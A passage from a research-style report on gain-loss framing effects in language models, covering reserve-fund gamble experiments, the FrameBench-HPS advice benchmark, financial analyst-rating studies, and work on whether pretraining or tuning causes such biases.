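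The gaps may be smaller for several reasons. The models had more facts to go on, so the scenario's wording may have influenced them less. The cards also contain both wordings. The Benefits card describes what each option keeps and the Worst case card describes what it loses, so a model that opened both had read "$200,000" and "$400,000 is lost" whichever version of the scenario it started with. Models with cards also had to select cards before answering, while models without them answered in one step, so part of the drop between no cards and two may come from the change of format.

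The most serious difficulty is that the cards favor the safe option. Only the Benefits card gives an advantage of the gamble. The others mostly describe it as slower, less reliable or more harmful if it fails, and models that could open three or four cards read Worst case in at least 90% of runs. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so arguments against the gamble could raise that share only under loss wording, where it was 38%. The gap would therefore have narrowed even if GPT-4.1 had remained just as sensitive to wording.

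The odds of a safe choice, meaning the number of safe choices divided by the number of gambles, show how this can happen. Chandramouli and Gernand fitted a logistic regression to all the versions of the scenarios together to estimate how much loss wording multiplies those odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, loss wording cut the odds to about an eighth of their value under gain wording, both with no cards and with four, yet the framing gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four.

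The same change in odds can produce gaps of different sizes in percentage points. Suppose a model makes 97% safe choices under gain wording, which is odds of about 32 to 1. If loss wording cuts those odds to an eighth, they fall to about 4 to 1, or 80% safe choices, so the gap is 17 points. If the cards make the gamble so unattractive that the share under gain wording rises to 99.5%, the odds are 199 to 1. An eighth of that is about 25 to 1, or 96%, so the gap is under 4 points.

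The smaller gap still helps clients, because fewer of them would get different answers to the same question. But the gap may not shrink when the evidence is evenly balanced. An experiment with equally good arguments for both options would show whether more reading reduces sensitivity to wording, and nobody appears to have run one with these scenarios.

### Why GPT-4o-mini went the other way

GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points with no cards to 36 with two, then rose to 59 with three and 66 with four. The 30-point increase from two cards to four is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 18 to 42). Most of the increase came from the loss wording, under which GPT-4o-mini's share of safe choices fell from 60% to 34%. Under the gain wording, its share rose from 96% to 100%.

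With four cards rather than none, however, GPT-4o-mini made more safe choices under both wordings. The share rose from 83% to 100% under gain wording and from 23% to 34% under loss wording, so the gap between the wordings grew from 60 to 66 points.

GPT-4o-mini moved back towards the gamble when the limit rose from two cards to four. The slant of the cards can't explain this, since most of the extra material gave reasons against gambling. The Benefits card, which mentions the chance to secure everything, may explain it: GPT-4o-mini opened that card in 41% of runs at the two-card limit and 86% at the four-card limit. But GPT-4.1's use of the card rose even more, from 12% to 82%, and its gap shrank. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test what caused the shift. Qwen3 235B showed a milder version of the pattern, with gaps of 2, 7 and 10 points. A model with more to read therefore doesn't necessarily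 handle wording better.

### The fund on its own

The figures so far combine scenarios about money with scenarios about lives, equipment and forest. The study's supplement lists counts for each scenario separately, but only for the runs with cards, and with the three card limits combined. Those counts are enough to calculate the gap for the reserve fund and compare it with the gap for the outbreak.

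| Model | Safe choices, fund preserved | Safe choices, fund lost | Gap, fund | Gap, outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 90 of 90 | 87 of 89 | 2 | 33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89 of 90 | 90 of 90 | −1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 of 90 | 88 of 90 | 2 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89 of 90 | 78 of 90 | 12 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 of 90 | 19 of 90 | 79 | 53 |

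Four models, including GPT-4.1, gave almost the same answers about the fund under both wordings, and Llama 4 Maverick's answers differed modestly. GPT-4o-mini protected $200,000 every time when the text was about preserving money, but gambled with the whole fund in 71 of 90 runs when it was about losing money. Testing only GPT-4o-mini or only GPT-4.1 would therefore give a misleading picture of how much wording matters.

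The fund differs from the outbreak in its odds as well as its subject. Its gamble has a vague 10% to 50% chance, and its Worst case card describes total loss as "likely". The wildfire has the same vague odds, and in every model except GPT-4o-mini its gap was smaller than that of the storm, which has the exact one-in-three chance. The odds may therefore explain the fund's small gaps better than the subject of money does, so most of these models may not be steadier about money than about lives. There are no separate figures for the fund without cards, so its initial gap is unknown.

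For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak version in which "400 people will die for certain", which closely resembles the famous disease problem. The outbreak gap may be larger because the models recognized that problem or because they responded to the explicit mention of deaths. Without the outbreak, the gap with cards is at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 points for GPT-4o.

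The framing gap also depended on the exact sentences used. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, write two paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the same numbers and the same gain or loss framing. For example, "$200,000 is preserved for certain" became "$200,000 of the fund will definitely be kept". Without cards, the framing gap differed between the original and its paraphrases by 7 points in the steadiest model and 50 in the least steady. With cards, the difference was 12 points or less in four models, up to 20 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 35 and 48 in GPT-4o-mini. A gap measured with a single pair of sentences is therefore a poor estimate of how a model will respond when a client words the question differently.

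### The same cards in the hands of students

In October 2026, 198 Penn State students made the same four choices in an online survey. They opened up to four cards per scenario, one at a time, and decided when to stop. After opening no cards or one, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones, a gap of 19 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30). The gap was −4 points with two or three cards and 6 points with all four, and neither differs clearly from zero.

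That looks like the pattern in the models, but the design can't support the comparison. The students saw only the original scenarios, in which the outbreak and the fund were always worded as gains and the storm and the wildfire as losses. The gain scenarios also always came first, and many students had stopped reading by the second half of the survey. They opened all four cards in 54% of the gain-worded decisions but only 34% of the loss-worded ones. Those who opened few cards may have been tired, uninterested or already sure of their choice. The 19-point gap could reflect any of these differences as well as the wording.

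Whatever caused the students' gap, only 67% of their choices were safe even with all four cards and gain wording. The models made safe choices at least 96% of the time with cards and gain wording. The students evidently disagreed about whether the gamble was worth taking, while each model gave nearly the same answer on every run.

### A money gamble with a starting payment

A purer test of financial wording keeps the final amounts identical. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1979. In one, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves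 $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability.

The researchers collected 100 answers from each model. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern every time, taking the sure gain in the first question and gambling in the second. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both questions every time. The reversals are more striking because both questions were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate.

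These models are all several generations old, and their answers may partly reflect memory because the questions are among the best known in behavioral economics. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but the newer models dated from 2023 and 2024. The researchers also repeated an experiment in which people look at a chart of a share price and decide how much to invest. It concerns portfolio choice, but it compares different price histories, and a model may have good reason to invest different amounts in different shares.

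The setting of a gamble can matter as much as its wording. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found stronger framing effects in military and sporting scenarios than in civilian and trade ones. The effect was reversed in a scenario about changing careers, and the human pattern disappeared when the choices were purely mathematical. Framing effects in military or sporting scenarios are therefore weak evidence of how wording would affect a model's advice about a pension.

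### Analyst ratings and gold news

Research set in financial markets tends to use "framing" more loosely. Usually an opinion or the tone of a text changes, and sometimes nothing in the input changes.

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies from Yahoo Finance. Each opens with the analyst's rating of the shares: bullish (expected to do well), neutral or bearish. Analysts are known to be optimistic, and 72% of these ratings were bullish while only 0.3% were bearish. Hu and Zhao asked 19 models to act as investors and give their own rating after reading one of three versions of the report: the original, one without the opening sentence that gives the rating, or one with a false rating in its place.

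Without the rating, GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst in 87.4% of cases, because the rest of the report supported the same rating. With the rating, it agreed in 94.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 79.5% to 90.6%. When given a false rating, GPT-5.1 adopted it in 33.5% of cases. Coincidence could account for at most 12.6% of cases, because GPT-5.1 had agreed with the real analyst in the other 87.4% when it saw no rating. GPT-4.1 adopted the false rating in 48.8% of cases, where coincidence could account for at most 10.5%. Among the small open models, the rate ranged from 11% for Gemma 7B to 60% for Mistral 7B.

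So a single sentence at the top of a report of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) can change a model's investment view. This is not a framing effect in the sense used here, because "the analyst is bullish" and "the analyst is bearish" are different facts, and an investor who knows nothing else has some reason to consider an expert's view. Following a rating that the rest of the report contradicts is harder to defend, but the error is in how the model weighs an opinion.

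Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with how the shares later performed. Most models that had read the analyst's rating were right about 33% of the time, as were the analysts. About 40% of the shares turned out neutral by Hu and Zhao's classification, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have beaten all of them. When the researchers deleted every sentence containing strongly subjective words, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 35.9%. This deletion comes closer to testing the effect of tone, but it also removed facts, because sentences with loaded words often contain them.

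In an earlier study, *Can ChatGPT Overcome Behavioral Biases in the Financial Sector?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) presented their method as a remedy for framing. They had GPT-3.5-turbo score Chinese news items about gold from −1 (bad for the price) to 1 (good), and simulated trading on the scores from January 2018 to June 2023. Buying and holding gold returned 63.5%, and trading on simple scores returned 63.4%. A longer procedure, in which the model classified the news, scored it and then reconsidered the score from a long-term perspective, returned 80.4%.

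Liu and colleagues didn't reword any news item while keeping its meaning to see whether its score changed, so the higher return doesn't show that the model had overcome a framing effect. The trading rules also differed. With simple scores, the program averaged five news items and traded against the result, buying when the news looked bad, whereas with the longer procedure it averaged 20 items and traded with the result. Either change could alter the return. The closest the researchers came to testing wording was writing their prompts in both Chinese and English, and the scores usually differed by less than 0.1 between the two languages.

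Their example of framing in finance has a similar problem. People expect a fund that has just had a bad year to recover, yet they prefer a fund with five years of small profits to one with four years of large profits and then a loss. ChatGPT gave the same answers. But these are different questions about different funds, so a person can consistently give both answers.

*Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) came closer to the strict definition by restating investment scenarios in different words and languages and checking whether a model's preferences changed. Later research has mostly studied other biases. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) reviews work on models' preferences for certain sectors and company sizes, on the order in which a prompt lists two investments, and on foreign markets. Reversing the order leaves the facts unchanged, so it is a fair test of consistency, but it doesn't test the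 wording of gains and losses.

### From gambles to clients

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* comes closest to testing financial advice under two equivalent wordings. A quarter of its 240 scenarios are financial. In one, a user is considering whether to put $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The user says either that there is a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome or that there is a 40% chance of not getting one, then asks what to do. The prompt omits how much the startup might return, whether the user has debts and when the user will need the money, all of which an adviser would want to know. The published results also combine finance with health, education and careers, and legal matters, so there is no separate figure for the financial questions.

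The financial evidence is now better than the medical evidence on whether wording changes a model's choice, but the medical evidence is better on whether it changes a model's advice. The lung cancer study used one vignette and two models from an earlier generation, while Chandramouli and Gernand tested six later models on four topics, with both wordings of each topic and with paraphrases. However, GPT-4 answered the lung cancer case as a clinician, wrote a recommendation in its own words, and could be compared with physicians who had faced a similar choice. In the reserve fund test, the prompt described the model as "a participant in a decision-making study" and requested a single letter. Nobody asked the model for advice, and there were no professional advisers to compare it with.

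Researchers who build tests of wording have also focused more on medicine than on finance. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 453 cases in which a model must decide which patient to treat first, alongside legal cases and moral dilemmas, but no financial cases. Its rewordings stress particular values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid detail, so they don't measure the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses. Still, when the text stressed the short term for one patient and the long term for the other, Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice in 79% of cases, compared with 42% for a plain paraphrase, and there is no equivalent figure for any financial decision.

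A better financial test would begin with real clients, and *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) has already done part of this. The researchers gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the profiles of 800 American households from a Federal Reserve survey. Each profile states the client's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, and the client's answer to a question about how much financial risk they will accept. The models recommended what share of the assets to hold in stocks. The same people answered the risk question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% of them gave a different answer the second time. The researchers changed only that answer in the profiles.

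The recommended share changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for clients whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. "Average risk" and "no risk" are different answers that should lead to different advice, so this is not a framing effect either. But wording could still affect a portfolio indirectly. Bakshi and colleagues name framing as one reason people answer the risk question differently on different days. If a questionnaire that emphasizes losses led a client to choose the next more cautious answer, these models would on average recommend 20 to 28 points less in stocks, even if wording had no direct effect on their advice.

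They would do so partly because they give little weight to anything else about the client. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models base investment advice mainly on stated risk tolerance and neglect age, income, liquidity needs and the time until the client needs the money. When Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households as completely unwilling to take risks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age or wealth. Yet a 30-year-old saving for retirement can recover from a loss more easily than a 64-year-old about to retire, even if both dislike losses.

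Adding one sentence to these profiles would turn them into a framing test. The sentence could say that a fund has an 80% chance of being worth more in five years than today, or that it has a 20% chance of not being worth more. The facts about the household, including the client's age, income and savings, would stay the same, and the repeated prompts would show how much the recommendation varies by chance. A model that put 60% of the client's assets into the fund after the first version and 45% after the second would be giving different advice about the same risk.

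## How often does advice change when only the stated probability is reversed?

FrameBench-HPS is a set of test questions from October 2026. In each question, a user describes a decision, gives either the chance that it will turn out well or the chance that it won't, and asks "What should I do?" The two versions are otherwise identical. Yuyao Zhang and colleagues, who present the test in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, put the questions to seven models. Swapping the probability sentence changed the recommendation in about a third of cases, but hardly ever from "yes" to "no" or the reverse.

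### The questions

One health question comes from a user who is considering a treatment that a doctor has recommended for a chronic condition. In the gain frame, the user writes that there is a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive health outcome. In the loss frame, there is a 40% chance that it will not. The question about putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup has the same structure, with "a positive financial outcome" in place of the health outcome.

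Both versions state the same risk, but the loss wording expresses the bad outcome only by adding "not". Failing to reach "a positive financial outcome" could mean anything from breaking even to losing the full $8,000, whereas "10% die" names a specific harm. The results may therefore differ from those produced by switching between survival and death rates.

GPT-5 wrote 288 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept and edited 240: 60 each on health, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. They gave each scenario four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 2,880 prompts. Two reviewers checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision with the same facts. The wording the researchers call neutral ("The estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%") mentions only the good outcome,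 as the gain wording does, so it can't be used to tell whether gain wording makes a model more favorable or loss wording makes it less so.

None of these questions came from real users, and they are very short. A patient would normally name the condition and might mention side effects or other treatments. With so little other information, a model may give the probability sentence more weight than it would in a longer conversation.

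Every model had to give a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain", a brief explanation, and three scores from 1 to 5. The scores rated how risky the action is, the model's own confidence, and "actionability", or how strongly the answer supports a concrete course of action. Each prompt went to the model separately, so no model received two versions of a question together.

Let *y*ᴳ be the recommendation under gain wording and *y*ᴸ the recommendation under loss wording. A category change occurs when *y*ᴳ ≠ *y*ᴸ. A direct reversal is a category change between "yes" and "no", so a move from "yes" to "uncertain" is a category change but not a direct reversal.

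### From "uncertain" to "no"

The models gave valid answers to all three wordings in 6,644 combinations of model, scenario and probability. The recommendation changed category in 2,153 of these, or 32.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 34.4%).

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Cases | Share of all 6,644 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Uncertain or no | One step more favorable | 129 | 1.9% |
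| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 | 0.6% |

Excluding the 42 direct reversals, loss wording produced the less favorable recommendation in 1,982 cases and the more favorable one in 129. This ratio of about 15 to 1 is far too lopsided to be random variation.

A test that counted only direct reversals would find 42 of the 2,153 changes, or about one in 51, and would report a high consistency rate of 99.4%. It would miss changes between "no" and "uncertain", which matter to a user asking about an operation or an investment because "no" advises against it and "uncertain" leaves the question open. In nearly a fifth of all cases, which of these two answers the user received depended on the probability sentence.

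The low reversal rate is consistent with the large framing gaps in earlier experiments. In the reserve fund test, a model had to choose A or B even if it had no clear preference. GPT-4o-mini had a framing gap of 60 points there when given no extra information, but on FrameBench-HPS it directly reversed its advice in only 2% of cases. FrameBench-HPS also allows the answer "uncertain", and most changes are to or from that answer. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the two figures measure different things.

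Loss wording also raised the average scores, by 0.29 points for risk, 0.35 for confidence and 0.23 for actionability. The higher confidence is consistent with the changes in the recommendations. "Uncertain" became "no" about twice as often as "yes" became "uncertain", so loss wording led to more definite answers overall, most of them against the action.

Each of the four fields supplies up to 1,680 comparisons (60 scenarios × 4 probabilities × 7 models), enough for separate estimates, but Zhang and colleagues report only combined figures. The rate of change could be well below a third for health and well above it for finance, or the reverse. The scenarios also have no correct answers, so when the advice changes category, we can't tell which recommendation, if either, was better.

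### Larger effects when success is unlikely

Loss wording raised the risk score most when the chance of success was low. The table shows how much the average scores rose or fell when the wording changed from gain to loss.

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Change in risk score | Change in confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that it will | 80% chance that it will not | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 40% chance that it will | 60% chance that it will not | +0.29 | +0.56 |
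| 60% chance that it will | 40% chance that it will not | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% chance that it will | 20% chance that it will not | +0.11 | −0.14 |

The confidence scores suggest that loss wording turns "uncertain" into "no" mainly when success is unlikely, and "yes" into "uncertain" mainly when success is likely. The first of these two common changes should raise confidence and the second should lower it, as happens slightly at 80%. This is inferred from average scores, not from counts of recommendations at each probability.

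The models might have misread the loss wording because it depends on the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that even recent models often misread negation. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any answer except Madrid is correct. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%.

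Misreading can't explain the pattern in FrameBench-HPS, however. A model that overlooked the "not" in "an 80% chance that it will not" would read this as an 80% chance of success and give the action a lower risk score than under "a 20% chance that it will". The models gave it a higher score, and by the widest margin of all. When success is likely, the same mistake would make a 20% chance of failure look like a 20% chance of success and raise the risk score sharply, but the actual rise was smallest there. If the models did misread some negations, the true effect of the wording at low chances of success is probably larger than the measured one.

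### What readers notice in the answers

The risk and confidence scores come from the models themselves, and the prompt didn't define what a 2 or a 4 meant. To check whether a reader would notice a difference in the text, the researchers sampled 140 pairs of answers, with equal numbers from each model, field and probability. Three raters with a background in computer science scored every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it, which wording it responded to or what scores the model gave.

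| Raters' judgment | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risky the action sounds | 3.24 | 3.51 | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.38) |
| How directly the answer guides the user | 3.23 | 3.55 | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.49) |
| How certain the answer sounds | 3.36 | 3.44 | 0.08 (−0.09 to 0.24) |

The difference in perceived risk is almost the same as the 0.29-point difference in the models' own scores. Perceived certainty did not differ significantly, although the models had rated themselves more confident under loss wording, so their confidence scores are a poor guide to how certain an answer sounds. The raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.57 for risk, 0.48 for directness and 0.42 for certainty. An answer may also repeat the user's phrase about a 40% chance of failure, which could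 let a rater guess the frame.

A quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale is a modest difference, so the fixed format may make the changes look larger than they would in ordinary prose. A model could write nearly the same cautious paragraph under both wordings and still label one "uncertain" and the other "no".

In a medical experiment, the answer format changed the advice of three of the five models tested. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave the models a case of worsening asthma that called for emergency care. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D for the level of urgency, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer freely, all three recommended emergency care every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right in all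 25 runs with either format.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also among the seven models in FrameBench-HPS, so the format may affect some of its results more than others. The format was identical for the gain and loss versions, so it can't alone create a difference between them, but it can magnify or hide one. The human ratings are only a partial check on this, because the raters read explanations that each model wrote in the fixed format after giving its label. A stronger check would collect free-form advice under both wordings and have raters sort it into "yes", "no" and "uncertain".

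### Separating wording from chance

A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so some category changes would appear even if wording had no influence. Researchers often limit this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0. Zhang and colleagues report doing so for all seven models. Some variation usually remains even then. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 produced distinct texts in about 24% of repeated runs. Two different texts can contain the same recommendation, so a test of advice needs to measure how often the recommendation itself changes by chance.

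Same-frame disagreement is how often a model's recommendations differ when it gets the identical prompt again. The researchers measured it for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 of the scenarios, which they rewrote by hand in a more conversational style. They ran each prompt three times. The three runs of a gain prompt form three pairs, and so do the three runs of the matching loss prompt. Pairing every gain run with every loss run gives nine pairs across the frames.

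Recommendations differed in 7.1% of the same-frame pairs (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 8.7%) and in 34.3% of the cross-frame pairs (31.5% to 37.1%). To see why the first figure is the right baseline, suppose that a model gives answer *k* with probability *g*ₖ under gain wording and *l*ₖ under loss wording. If the runs are independent, two gain runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ*g*ₖ², two loss runs with probability 1 − Σ*l*ₖ², and a gain run and a loss run with probability 1 − Σ*g*ₖ*l*ₖ. Subtracting the average of the two same-frame rates from the cross-frame rate leaves

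½ Σ(*g*ₖ − *l*ₖ)².

If the wording has any effect, pairs of runs with different wordings will disagree more often than pairs with the same wording. If it has no effect, both kinds of pairs will disagree equally often. For example, a model that answers "uncertain" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time under both wordings will disagree with itself in 18% of pairs of either kind. The actual difference of 27 percentage points is far too large to be random variation between runs.

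The more natural phrasing did not remove the effect either. On the same 32 scenarios, the three models changed category in 36.8% of cases with the original templates and 34.2% with the conversational versions, a difference within the margin of error. (The rate fell much further when the researchers put both probabilities into one sentence.)

GPT-5 was not part of the repeat test, so nobody can tell how much of its rate of change on FrameBench-HPS is due to chance. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, which is hard to reconcile with every model having been run at a temperature of 0.

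### Differences between models

All seven models changed some of their recommendations, but one did so far more often than the rest.

| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
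| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, also the outlier in the reserve fund test, raises the overall figure; the other six models average about 27%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 together account for roughly 33 of the 42 direct reversals.

The ranking of the models depends on the measure and on the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, but its risk score rose by only about a third as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed category more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main test (32.6% against 22.8%), but less often on the 32 conversational scenarios (14.1% against 32.0%). Either the new phrasing or the smaller set of scenarios could explain the reversal. GPT-4o-mini was the least consistent in both tests, with a 56.5% rate of category changes on the conversational scenarios, but the table is weak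 evidence for preferring any one of the other six models.

Several of these models will soon be unavailable. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on January 14, 2027. Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users since September 2026 and released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is still available, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists many newer Claude models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. FrameBench-HPS has no results for these newer models.

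Researchers can run the same 2,880 prompts on the newer models, but not always with the same settings. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject a temperature of 0, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. Anyone repeating the test will need to run each prompt several times and measure same-frame disagreement for every model, not just three.

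## Why are models sensitive to framing, and does step-by-step reasoning remove it?

Reversing the stated probability in FrameBench-HPS changed the category of advice from two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases. The advice of GPT-4.1-mini, a conversational model, changed slightly less often. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found instead that gain and loss framing of money gambles hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones. The two studies define "frame" differently and use different tasks.

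Language models could pick up framing effects at either of the two usual stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. That text contains many examples of people reacting differently to "90% survive" and "10% die", as well as accounts of the famous framing experiments. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with suitable answers, and many add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. This stage may strengthen the effect, because the people who write and rate the answers have the same biases.

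### Pretraining or instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. One of its tests was for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes that prospect theory also describes. This was the closest it came to testing gain and loss wording, which it did not vary. In one version of the test, a model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, both probabilities were four times as high, so the choice was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000.

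If *u* is the value someone puts on an amount, and winning nothing has a value of 0, the options in the first version are worth 0.2 × *u*(4,000) and 0.25 × *u*(3,000). In the second version, both values are four times as large, so the preference should stay the same, but people often switch to the $3,000 once it is certain.

The bias score is the share of $3,000 choices in the second version minus the share in the first. GPT-3 scored 0.00 before tuning, 0.24 in a version with instruction tuning and 0.67 in a version that was also trained on human feedback. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29, while T5's increase from 0.09 to 0.17 was not significant. Tuned models also showed more belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

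A score near zero doesn't always mean a model is unbiased, because the model may not be weighing the options at all. In another test, untuned GPT-3 nearly always picked whichever option came last. The researchers also gave untuned models a few unrelated questions with answers to show them the format. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. Mistral may therefore have had the tendency since pretraining, and tuning may only have made it visible.

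Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated this by swapping the instruction data of two models. OLMo-7B normally receives a set of dialogues and T5-11B a collection of language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset separately, three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. They then scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, including the framing effect.

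A model's 32 scores form a profile, and the distance between two profiles shows how much the models' biases differ. Models with different instruction data were about 4% farther apart than models with the same data, while models with different pretraining were about 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining. The certainty effect also tracked pretraining more closely than instruction data. With its usual tuning, OLMo had a negative score and T5 a positive one. After their instruction data were swapped, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models positive ones. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned also grouped mainly by pretraining.

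Pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, though a 12% difference in distance is modest. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the difference may not come from the pretraining text alone. Human text remains a plausible source of the framing effect, but nobody has isolated its contribution. Neither study removed human reactions to gains and losses from the training text to see whether the effect disappeared, and the 2025 study gives no separate result for framing.

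Tuning also doesn't always make a model's errors more human-like. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found that intuitive mistakes on trick questions became common as models grew larger, but mostly disappeared in later chat models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* summarizes their work.

### Memorized problems

A model may also show a framing effect because it has memorized a famous experiment, as GPT-4 may have done with the lung cancer case. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option as well as a choice, on an original framing problem and an edited version. The sure outcome and the gamble had the same expected value in both versions. In the original, loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, a shift in the same direction as in humans,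 but in the edited version it lowered that probability by 11 points.

Jev would show that reversal if it had learned the human answers to the original problem, but the editing may have changed something else that matters. The effect also barely appeared in Jev's actual choices. On the original problem, Jev chose the gamble in none of 500 answers under gain wording and 15 of 500 under loss wording, a framing gap of 3 percentage points.

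*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* offers indirect support. It found that models stick to learned patterns when a medical question departs from the textbook case.

But memory of particular problems can't explain the whole framing effect. GPT-5 and the researchers wrote new scenarios for FrameBench-HPS, so no textbook contained the answers, and the wording still changed about a third of the recommendations. In the reserve fund test, GPT-4o-mini had a larger gap on the fund than on the outbreak, even though the outbreak closely resembles the famous disease problem. Models may instead have learned from human text a general association between talk of failure and advice against acting.

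### Looking inside the models

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish two kinds of prompt using only the activations.

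The first probes were more than 99% accurate because they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only at the start of the unbiased prompts. The researchers then gave both kinds of prompt the same structure. For example, one version said that similar past cases are often a reliable guide, and the other said that they are not. The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy. This design is better, but the two versions give opposite advice, so a probe could separate them by that advice without detecting any bias in the model's decision.

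Changing the activations is a more direct test. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, which gave a direction *v*. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations *h* while the model was working:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*,

where α sets the strength of the change. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. But random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions achieved a reduction only 1.6% greater. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the model in any direction at all. The change was also costly in Qwen2.5-72B, which lost 19 percentage points on other benchmarks at the setting that worked best for biases of judgment.

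*CogBias* covers biases such as anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number) and a preference for the first option listed. It gives no separate result for gain and loss wording and includes no reasoning models, so its evidence on what happens inside a model during a framing effect is indirect.

### What Ge and colleagues measured

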